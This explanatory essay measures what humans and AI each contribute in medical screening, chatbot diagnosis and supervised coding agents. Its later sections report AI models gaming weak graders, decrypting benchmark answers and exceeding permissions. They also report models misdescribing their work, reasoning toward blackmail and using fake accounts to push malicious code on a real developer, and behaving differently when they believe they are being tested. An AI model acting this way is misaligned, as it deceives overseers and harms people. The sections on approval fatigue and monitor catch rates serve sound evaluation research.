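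*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, found a similar problem across many systems. The average AUC, the probability that an AI scores an image with cancer higher than one without, was 0.89, but the likely range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, the AI would score the image without cancer higher more than a quarter of the time. The review concluded that the evidence needed to replace radiologists altogether did not yet exist.

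The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the NHS had started recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. One gets the usual two readers, one gets AI in place of the second reader, and one gets AI triage much as in MASAI. Comparing the last two with the first will show whether the position of the AI matters. But at least one person will read every image, so EDITH will not directly test screening without a human reader.

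### Taking the machine away

In principle, switching AI off makes it easier to measure what it adds. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, doctors can use software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

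Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happened to doctors who had become used to such software. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software or not. The researchers compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after:

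| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the 19 doctors, all experienced, worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the result surprising and thought overreliance on AI might be part of the cause.

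Suppose the doctors really did lose skill. Someone who ran an ablation after the introduction, by comparing days with AI and days without it, would find that the AI added 2.9 points. But compared with the same doctors before they had the software, the doctors with AI were 3.1 points worse. The two results fit together as follows:

measured benefit = (with AI − before) + (before − after, without AI)

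2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

The last term is the skill the doctors lost. An ablation after deployment includes this loss in the machine's measured benefit, because the doctors now do worse when the machine is off. A hospital could then conclude that it should rely on the machine even more.

The same numbers could also arise without any loss of skill. If patients in the later period had fewer adenomas to find, 22.4% could be the normal rate for a doctor without AI, and the software would be adding 2.9 points. Even the doctors with AI did worse than unaided doctors had done before, although the software helps in randomised trials, which is a reason to suspect that something else changed. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a drop, but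 they could not rule out everything that had changed over those months.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal". Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, still treats the Polish result as an early warning from a single study. It found no other direct evidence of skill loss that met its criteria.

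Loss of skill could also have affected MASAI's results, because the same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. In the interim analysis, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, and the researchers had expected about 5 from the programme's earlier record. There is no sign of a large loss of skill, but the 95% interval of 4.4 to 5.8 does not rule out a small one.

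A hospital that wants to know what AI adds should therefore record how well its doctors do before they start using it. It could also let some doctors work without AI for longer and compare them with those using it over the same months. This gets harder as the software spreads. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

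A mammogram is the same image whether a radiologist or an AI system reads it, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. The user therefore affects both the answer and what happens to it afterwards.

In the best-known early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Experts marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

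Doctors with access to the model therefore did hardly better than doctors without it, and much worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors had asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The model also had human help, because the researchers wrote the prompt that produced its 92% score.

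In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), an Oxford-led team gave written scenarios about an illness to 1,298 people in Britain without medical training. The team asked participants what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the rest could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

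When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% for people who had no assigned chatbot.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations, so around 25 percentage points of the loss occurred before the model had given a good answer. People often left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. About another 35 points were lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. It often listed several possibilities, and people had no good way to tell which one mattered.

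Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap was smaller for deciding what to do next, such as whether to call an ambulance, which usually matters more to a patient than naming the disease. Given the full scenarios, the models alone chose the right kind of care only 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without them.

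Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong unrealistically often, and no patient depended on the answers, so losses in practice are probably smaller.

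Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In another trial in Sánchez's review, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned worse than those given correct ones. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

The models in these trials are now well out of date, and trials with current ones are scarce. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one eligible randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, the GPT-4 trial. Newer models might recover some of the lost information by asking better questions. But a more capable model could widen the gap between how the machine performs alone and how the pair performs, if people still leave out important facts or ignore the right answer.

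### Better than the human, or better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for general patterns in 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, three of the four conditions needed for attribution. They distinguished between two kinds of success:

- In *human augmentation*, the pair does better than the human alone.
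- In *human–AI synergy*, the pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

Human-AI pairs often did better than people working alone, and on average they scored 0.64 standard deviations higher. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner working alone, so adding the weaker partner usually made the results worse.

The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The pair outperformed both the people and the AI working alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before people worked with capable chatbots, so the averages may not apply to current systems. Still, the pattern suggests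 that people who supervise a system that outperforms them may make its results worse.

The medical studies include very different cases:

| | Human alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, cancers found | 250 | 246 | 269 |
| Goh and colleagues, score for reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Bean and colleagues, relevant condition named | 47% | 95% | At most 34.5% |

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI together found more cancers than the two radiologists without AI or the AI alone, partly because adding a third reader who can flag more images rarely reduces the number of cancers found. A full test of synergy would also count false alarms. MASAI compared its AI group only with radiologists, not with AI alone, so it can't show synergy.

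Augmentation is the right test for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge and is deciding whether to buy an AI system, but it doesn't measure whether adding the doctor improves on the machine alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the machine alone beat the pair by 16 points. That is a good reason to remove the doctor only if the machine would do as well with real patients.

### What a written case leaves out

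Somebody has already done much of the doctor's work before a written case reaches the machine. They have questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts to include. They may have left out a rash that turned out to be irrelevant and included a travel history that the patient forgot to mention. When the machine then gets the diagnosis right, part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the case.

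In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models had the same medical knowledge in both tests but did much worse when an untrained person had to supply the information. Patients simulated by another AI system got better results than the human participants did, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could overestimate how well it works with people.

Written cases also tend to have a definite answer that is hard to find, while many people who visit a clinic have something minor or nothing wrong. A machine that always looks for an interesting disease could do well on written cases but send many healthy people for tests. It may also have memorised the answers to published cases, although the ones that Goh and colleagues used had never been public.

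A written case might understate what a machine could do because the text is fixed, whereas a system built to see patients would ask follow-up questions and could request a test. The doctors in these trials also couldn't use what they would normally learn from seeing the patient. The 92% therefore isn't an upper limit on machine performance, nor is the 74% a fair measure of what doctors contribute in a clinic.

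Sánchez describes a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking its answers. A person took the photographs, but the system did the rest of the diagnosis, under the conditions in which clinics would use it.

A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did far worse. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The system missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice how poor the overall record was.

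A hospital could get closer to this kind of evidence for chatbots by having one interview patients before they see a doctor and hiding its conclusions from both patient and doctor. The doctor would then treat each patient as usual, and later tests would show whether the doctor and the chatbot had each been right. For safety, a second doctor would have to watch for urgent cases that the first had missed, but the chatbot would still have to gather its own information, and its answers would not change the first doctor's.

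## Software agents: how much of the success comes from the person approving the steps

A person who supervises a software agent can change the work while it is going on, unlike a radiologist, who judges a finished image. For example, a programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug describes the task and may review a plan. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands. Until August 2026, it normally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. The programmer can refuse a step, interrupt with a correction, and accept or reject the result. Other agents operate a web browser or desktop program, and their supervisors can also take over the mouse and keyboard.

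People leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions. Even so, experienced developers rarely accept a whole program at once. According to research reviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they repeatedly steer the agent and edit its output.

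### What a log of steps leaves out

A complete log of these actions still doesn't show which ones decided the outcome. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to find a post in a web forum about space. The agent reaches the list of forums but can't find the right one. A person selects the forum, and the agent then finds the post and opens the comments. The person took only one step, but the agent might never have finished without it. In another session, an impatient person might take half the steps even though the agent would have done them just as well.

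CowPilot is a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns. One of its measures, "agent-driven completion", counts the tasks in which the agent took the last step. Under this measure, the agent would get credit for the forum task.

The share of code each party wrote has the same weakness. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code people saved to their projects. Someone who wrote none of the code may still have chosen the design or noticed an important bug. Public data on proposed code changes are even less informative because they don't record how the person and the agent worked together. For this reason, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) puts four coding agents into a single "human-supervised" group.

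Asking the people involved adds some information. A questionnaire in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that did all the work from one that needed "a minor suggestion or two". But the person filling it in can only guess whether the agent would have recovered without that help.

Another approach is to compare supervisors. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task had a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate skill. A verified success is one backed by evidence such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work and its estimated value, and it suggests that the supervisor matters a lot. However, the classifier rated people's skill from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a session that went badly could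 make the person look like a novice.

### Running the same tasks with and without a person

A more direct test is to run the same tasks again without the supervisor, assuming the agent doesn't behave differently when it can tell that nobody is watching. Huq and colleagues did this with 27 web tasks, and three of the researchers acted as supervisors:

| Model running the agent | Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Steps taken by the person when together |
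|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | 47% |

With GPT-4o, the person took 15% of the steps, but removing the person lowered the success rate by 47 points, compared with 6 for removing the agent. The Shapley formula attributes 68 of the 95 points of success to the person. The agent mainly saved people effort, cutting their steps per task from 9.9 to 1.1. People succeeded less often with the weaker Llama model than they did alone.

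The earlier test was small, and its supervisors had designed the system. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent from Microsoft, used 162 tasks, but an AI model played the part of the human user. The agent alone completed 30.3% of the tasks. It completed 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each task, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent did. The agent asked for help in only 10% and 4.3% of tasks, respectively.

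The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied an answer when the agent gave none. The user with the written plans supplied answers in 18% of tasks. If most of those answers were right, they account for most of the gain, and the experiment mainly measured how well the user could answer the questions. *Magentic-UI* calls the gains a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in at any time. But real people also look away, so they might add less.

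*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested whether it matters who decides when the person helps. On harder tasks in a code editor, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 26.7% of the time alone, 33.3% when a person helped only if asked, and 73.3% when the person could take over at will. These percentages fit 4, 5 and 11 successes in 15 tasks, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but an agent running on a weaker model showed the same pattern.

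Most of the benefit therefore came from noticing that the agent needed help. The person took control 2.9 times per task and used the computer for 47.5 seconds in all, not counting time spent watching. The experiment didn't test the person alone, so we can't tell what the agent added.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, ran a stronger experiment with 45 real participants, all students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two programming tasks alone and two with an agent. The researchers also ran the agent by itself on 450 versions of the tasks, with and without help that was purely procedural:

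| Condition | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Agent with procedural help | 2.89% | 1.7–4.9% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12–28% |
| Person and agent | 31.11% | 23–41% |

To give procedural help, a researcher stepped in when the agent's process broke down but gave no advice about the problem. This added about 2 points, which approximates what a supervisor would add by approving every step without thinking. A person who worked on the problem with the agent added about 30. The pair also solved more tasks than the two could have solved in total by working separately. Both contributed ideas, and 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed.

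But Luo and colleagues chose tasks that the agents of mid-2025 almost always failed. They accepted a type of task only if their standard agent solved no more than 5% of the examples and no other leading model solved more than 10%. The agent's score of 0.67% therefore reflects this selection and is weak evidence of how much a supervisor adds in ordinary work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents will be able to do some of these tasks alone.

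### An ablation that removed too much

The difference between two runs measures the supervisor's contribution only if nothing else changes. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, tested a system in which AI agents and a medical specialist prepare clinical guidelines together. Two agents separately screen published studies to choose which to use, an AI reviewer flags their disagreements, and the specialist settles them. An AI assistant turns the specialist's instructions into commands.

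With the full system, precision (the share of chosen studies that belonged) was 84.6%, and recall (the share of relevant studies that the system chose) was 88.9%. In the ablation, precision fell to 66.1% and recall to 79.8%. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence for the value of human–AI collaboration. But they removed the specialist, the AI reviewer and the AI assistant together, and also replaced the pairs of agents with single ones, so any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

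The specialists' rulings can explain at most about half of the difference in errors between the two systems. According to the published counts, the full system chose 135 studies and the reduced one chose 155. Applying the percentages to these totals gives about 35 errors for the full system (21 studies wrongly included and 14 missed) and about 79 for the reduced one (53 and 26). The difference is 44, but the specialists ruled on only 22 disputed articles at this stage, so their rulings could have prevented at most 22 errors. The rest could be due to the second agent or to earlier help from the specialists, for instance in improving the searches.

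To isolate the specialist, the researchers could keep both agents and the reviewer, and let another AI model settle the disagreements.

### Approvals and interruptions

Companies can't rerun every session without its user, so they mostly have records of what users did. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next stop.)

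Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The Decoder, a technology news site, drew a less favourable conclusion from the same data, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

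Like disengagements in driving, interruptions happen for many reasons. In about 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction; 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help.

Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence that the agent improved than the fall in interventions alone, because inattention would also reduce interventions but wouldn't normally raise the success rate. Some of the improvement could still be due to staff learning to write better instructions.

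Approval rates are harder to interpret. Users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If people refuse only harmful actions, the refusal rate is the share of actions that are harmful multiplied by the catch rate. A refusal rate of 3% therefore fits very different situations:

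| | Harmful actions proposed | Catch rate | Actions refused | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive supervisor | 3% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive supervisor | 20% | 15% | 3% | 17% |

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another one, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch faulty plans either.

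### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An evaluator can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the agent's work without telling the supervisor where they are. If the evaluator plants 40 errors and the supervisor catches 26, the estimated catch rate is 65%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 79%.

If 7 errors per 100 tasks get past the supervisor, and the supervisor adds none, the masking formula gives a machine-alone rate of 7/(1 − 0.65), or 20 errors per 100 tasks. The ends of the interval give 13 and 33. A test with 40 planted errors therefore leaves a lot of doubt about how the agent would do alone.

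The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the supervisor catches only 40% of the agent's own errors, the agent's error rate without supervision is about 12 per 100 tasks, and the test has overstated it. If the evaluator instead starts from the errors that the supervisor corrected, the test understates the rate. With 13 corrections per 100 tasks, a catch rate of 65% implies 20 errors, but a rate of 40% implies about 33.

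Planting copies of the agent's past mistakes, about as often as it makes them, would reduce this problem. The evaluator should also count how often the supervisor refuses harmless actions, because someone who refused everything would catch all 40 errors.

How reliable an approver appears can depend on which errors it is tested on. Anthropic tested an automatic approver, an AI classifier that decides whether to allow each of an agent's actions. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The actions were of different kinds, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who looked only at the artificial attempts would have been too optimistic about the real ones.

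In a much larger test of people, also published by Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a harmless command that looked clearly dangerous. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

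An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, so removing the testers would lower the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own code. However, the commands were obviously dangerous, and subtler ones would probably be harder to catch. The test shows that approval can be nearly worthless as a safeguard, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer changing a live payment system.

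### Finding an error in an agent's work

People can also miss errors when they have time to review the whole record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI on several everyday tasks at once, and the errors were the agent's own. Among runs with enough time and no technical failures, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to work out the savings from an aquarium pass.

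Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. People caught the fewest errors when they used a flowchart of the agent's process and the most when they used a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

The third study tested a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old interface. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a company that judged the interface by speed and confidence would have overestimated how much it helped.

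### Whether using agents weakens the people who oversee them

A better interface may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People have to follow rapid actions while pursuing their own goals, and after many routine requests they stop paying attention. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice and know less about the current state of the project. They are then least prepared to step in when it matters most, a problem that Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The paper also warns that poor oversight could affect later models, because developers train models on human feedback.

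The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, and the finding that doctors got worse after using AI in colonoscopy is still disputed. A direct test would measure programmers' catch rates without an agent's help before and after they spent a year using agents.

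The best reply is that people can oversee an agent without approving each step. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". If frequent approval requests cause fatigue, a developer can have the agent ask only about important decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with such questions.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers. It cites the best agents' progress on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, where they went from solving under 2% of the problems to over 70% in about two years. But those problems come with a description of the fault and tests for the repair. A reviewer also has to notice harmful changes that nobody has described or written a test for.

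Anthropic's reply addresses fatigue better than loss of skill, because a person who is free to intervene still has to recognise the problem. The supervisor probably can't rely on the agent to ask for help either, since this added little in *ProSoftArena*. Newer agents may ask at better moments. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right times. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose judging agents partly by how easily people can check and steer them, which would give developers a reason to make errors easier for supervisors to notice.

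### Fewer approvals

Developers have used evidence that people approve steps inattentively to justify asking for fewer approvals. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, argue for this in Cursor, another coding tool, because people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Anthropic cited the 97% approval rate and the planted-command test when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

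In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks risky actions and lets the agent try another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The approval rate alone is a poor argument for this change because it could equally reflect attentive users and a reliable agent. The planted commands are much better evidence because they measure the catch rate. They support replacing hurried approvals with an automatic check, but not removing a careful reviewer or letting the agent run unchecked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

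Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was available as an option. It looked only at sessions its safety system had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be seriously harmful. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes has the same problem.

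The change of default in August allows a better test, because Anthropic at first kept manual approval as the default for large business customers. It could compare how the rate of serious harm across all sessions changed for those customers and for users whose default changed. The comparison would include many people who would never have switched to auto mode themselves, and whose approvals may have been more careful than average.

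## Models that recognise a test: removing the belief in being watched

When a coding agent stops asking for approval, it loses a sign that somebody is checking its work, and it may behave worse without that sign. Tests of new models have a similar problem. Developers judge a model largely by putting it in invented situations where it could cheat, deceive or do damage, and recent models often recognise these as tests. To find out how much a good result depends on this, an evaluator has to remove the model's belief that somebody is testing or watching it. ("Belief" here means only that the model's written reasoning or internal activity represents the situation as a test.)

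In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a test of whether its models exceed their permission when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Those samples came from Apollo's own testing, so they don't show how often Astra recognised OpenAI's test.

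Even if Astra had recognised every run as a test, it might have behaved just as well if it hadn't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act, recommends "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs, misbehaves at rate m₁ when it recognises a test, and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. Then

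rate in tests = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

Two models could each recognise 90% of tests and misbehave in 3% of all tests. The first misbehaves 3% of the time whether or not it recognises the test. The second misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 21% of the rest. If both suspect a test only 10% of the time in real use, the first will still misbehave 3% of the time, but the second will misbehave 19% of the time. Their overall test results and recognition rates are identical, so an evaluator can distinguish them only by changing whether they believe they are being tested.

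### Recognising a test can also make behavior worse

Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes how expectations about evaluation awareness changed. In 2025, research by OpenAI and Apollo suggested that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that this was not reliably true of Gemini. When Gemini treated an invented scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, it took more unethical actions. In one run, Gemini described the scenario in its reasoning as "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail.

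Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Researchers have to specify which belief they are removing. A model may be more careful if it expects someone to judge its conduct, but less careful if it thinks the situation is unreal, because nobody seems to be at risk. In the second case, a bad test result could overstate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

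That mistake can also do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found this when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

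AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the reason was better training or recognition of the test. More runs of the same kind couldn't settle this. If a newer model took no such action in another 43 runs, chance would be a poor explanation, since a model with the old rate would do the same in only about one of every 24,000 sets of 43 runs. But either better training or recognition of the test could still explain the result.

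### Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. The simplest way to study how recognising a test affects conduct is to compare misconduct in runs with and without such a remark. This comparison is only correlational, because whatever prompts the remark can also affect conduct.

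For example, imagine a model that always misbehaves 10% of the time in an obvious trap and 1% of the time in a routine task, whether or not it mentions a test:

| Scenario | Runs with a remark | Misconduct in those runs | Runs without a remark | Misconduct in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious trap | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Routine task | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Total | 900 | 81 (9%) | 1,100 | 29 (2.6%) |

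Recognising a test has no effect on misconduct here, but in the totals it appears to more than triple it. This is because the trap produces both more remarks about being tested and more misconduct. With a different mix of scenarios, recognition could appear to improve behaviour.

Comparing runs of the same scenario removes this particular error. But a run with longer reasoning may be more likely both to mention a test and to notice a rule against cheating. The runs without a remark will also include some in which the model recognised the test and didn't write it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that recognition of tests and reasoning about grading were significant and not always stated. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.)

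### Changing the reasoning or the prompt

An evaluator can avoid confounding by directly changing the model's belief about being watched while keeping the scenario the same. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo did this with models they had trained to avoid covert actions, which are harmful or forbidden acts that a model hides from the people it works for. They altered the statements about evaluation in the models' written reasoning and observed what the models did next. According to Gravity7's summary, reasoning about being evaluated made the models take fewer covert actions. An evaluator who judged the training method by test results alone would therefore credit it with some good behavior that depended on the models recognising the test.

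This is much better evidence than a comparison of remarks, but it applies only to the stated belief. A model can still represent the situation as a test after an evaluator deletes the sentence that says so. The edit may also have other effects. If the new text says the situation is real and the consequences are serious, for example, it might make the model more careful, and the evaluator would then underestimate the effect of recognising a test.

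A cheaper method is to change the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured "agent behaviour". The experiment compared two versions of Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards:

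| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Without the line announcing the test, the newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one. With the line, the difference was 46 points, so an evaluator who used only the announced test would report twice the improvement.

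peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a single environment and a single change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most revealing of the changes in an earlier post. The added line also gives the model two pieces of information, that this is a test and that the test is about behavior, and a model might cheat less because of the second. A useful control would be a line saying that the benchmark measures speed. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the line, so 34% isn't necessarily how often it would cheat if it suspected nothing.

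Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average across peralice's traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Less obvious tests suggest that this improvement was narrow. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with weak grading, and it sometimes misdescribed its solutions. Overall, peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

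### Dampening the internal signal

To deal with beliefs that a model doesn't state, researchers can change its internal activity. At each layer of a language model, the current state of the computation is a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on test scenarios and on ordinary conversations, and look for a consistent difference between the two sets of activations. That difference defines a direction, c. While the model is working on a new task, they change its activations a to

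a′ = a + αc

where α is the strength of the intervention. If c points from ordinary conversation towards tests, a positive α strengthens the signal that this is a test and a negative one dampens it.

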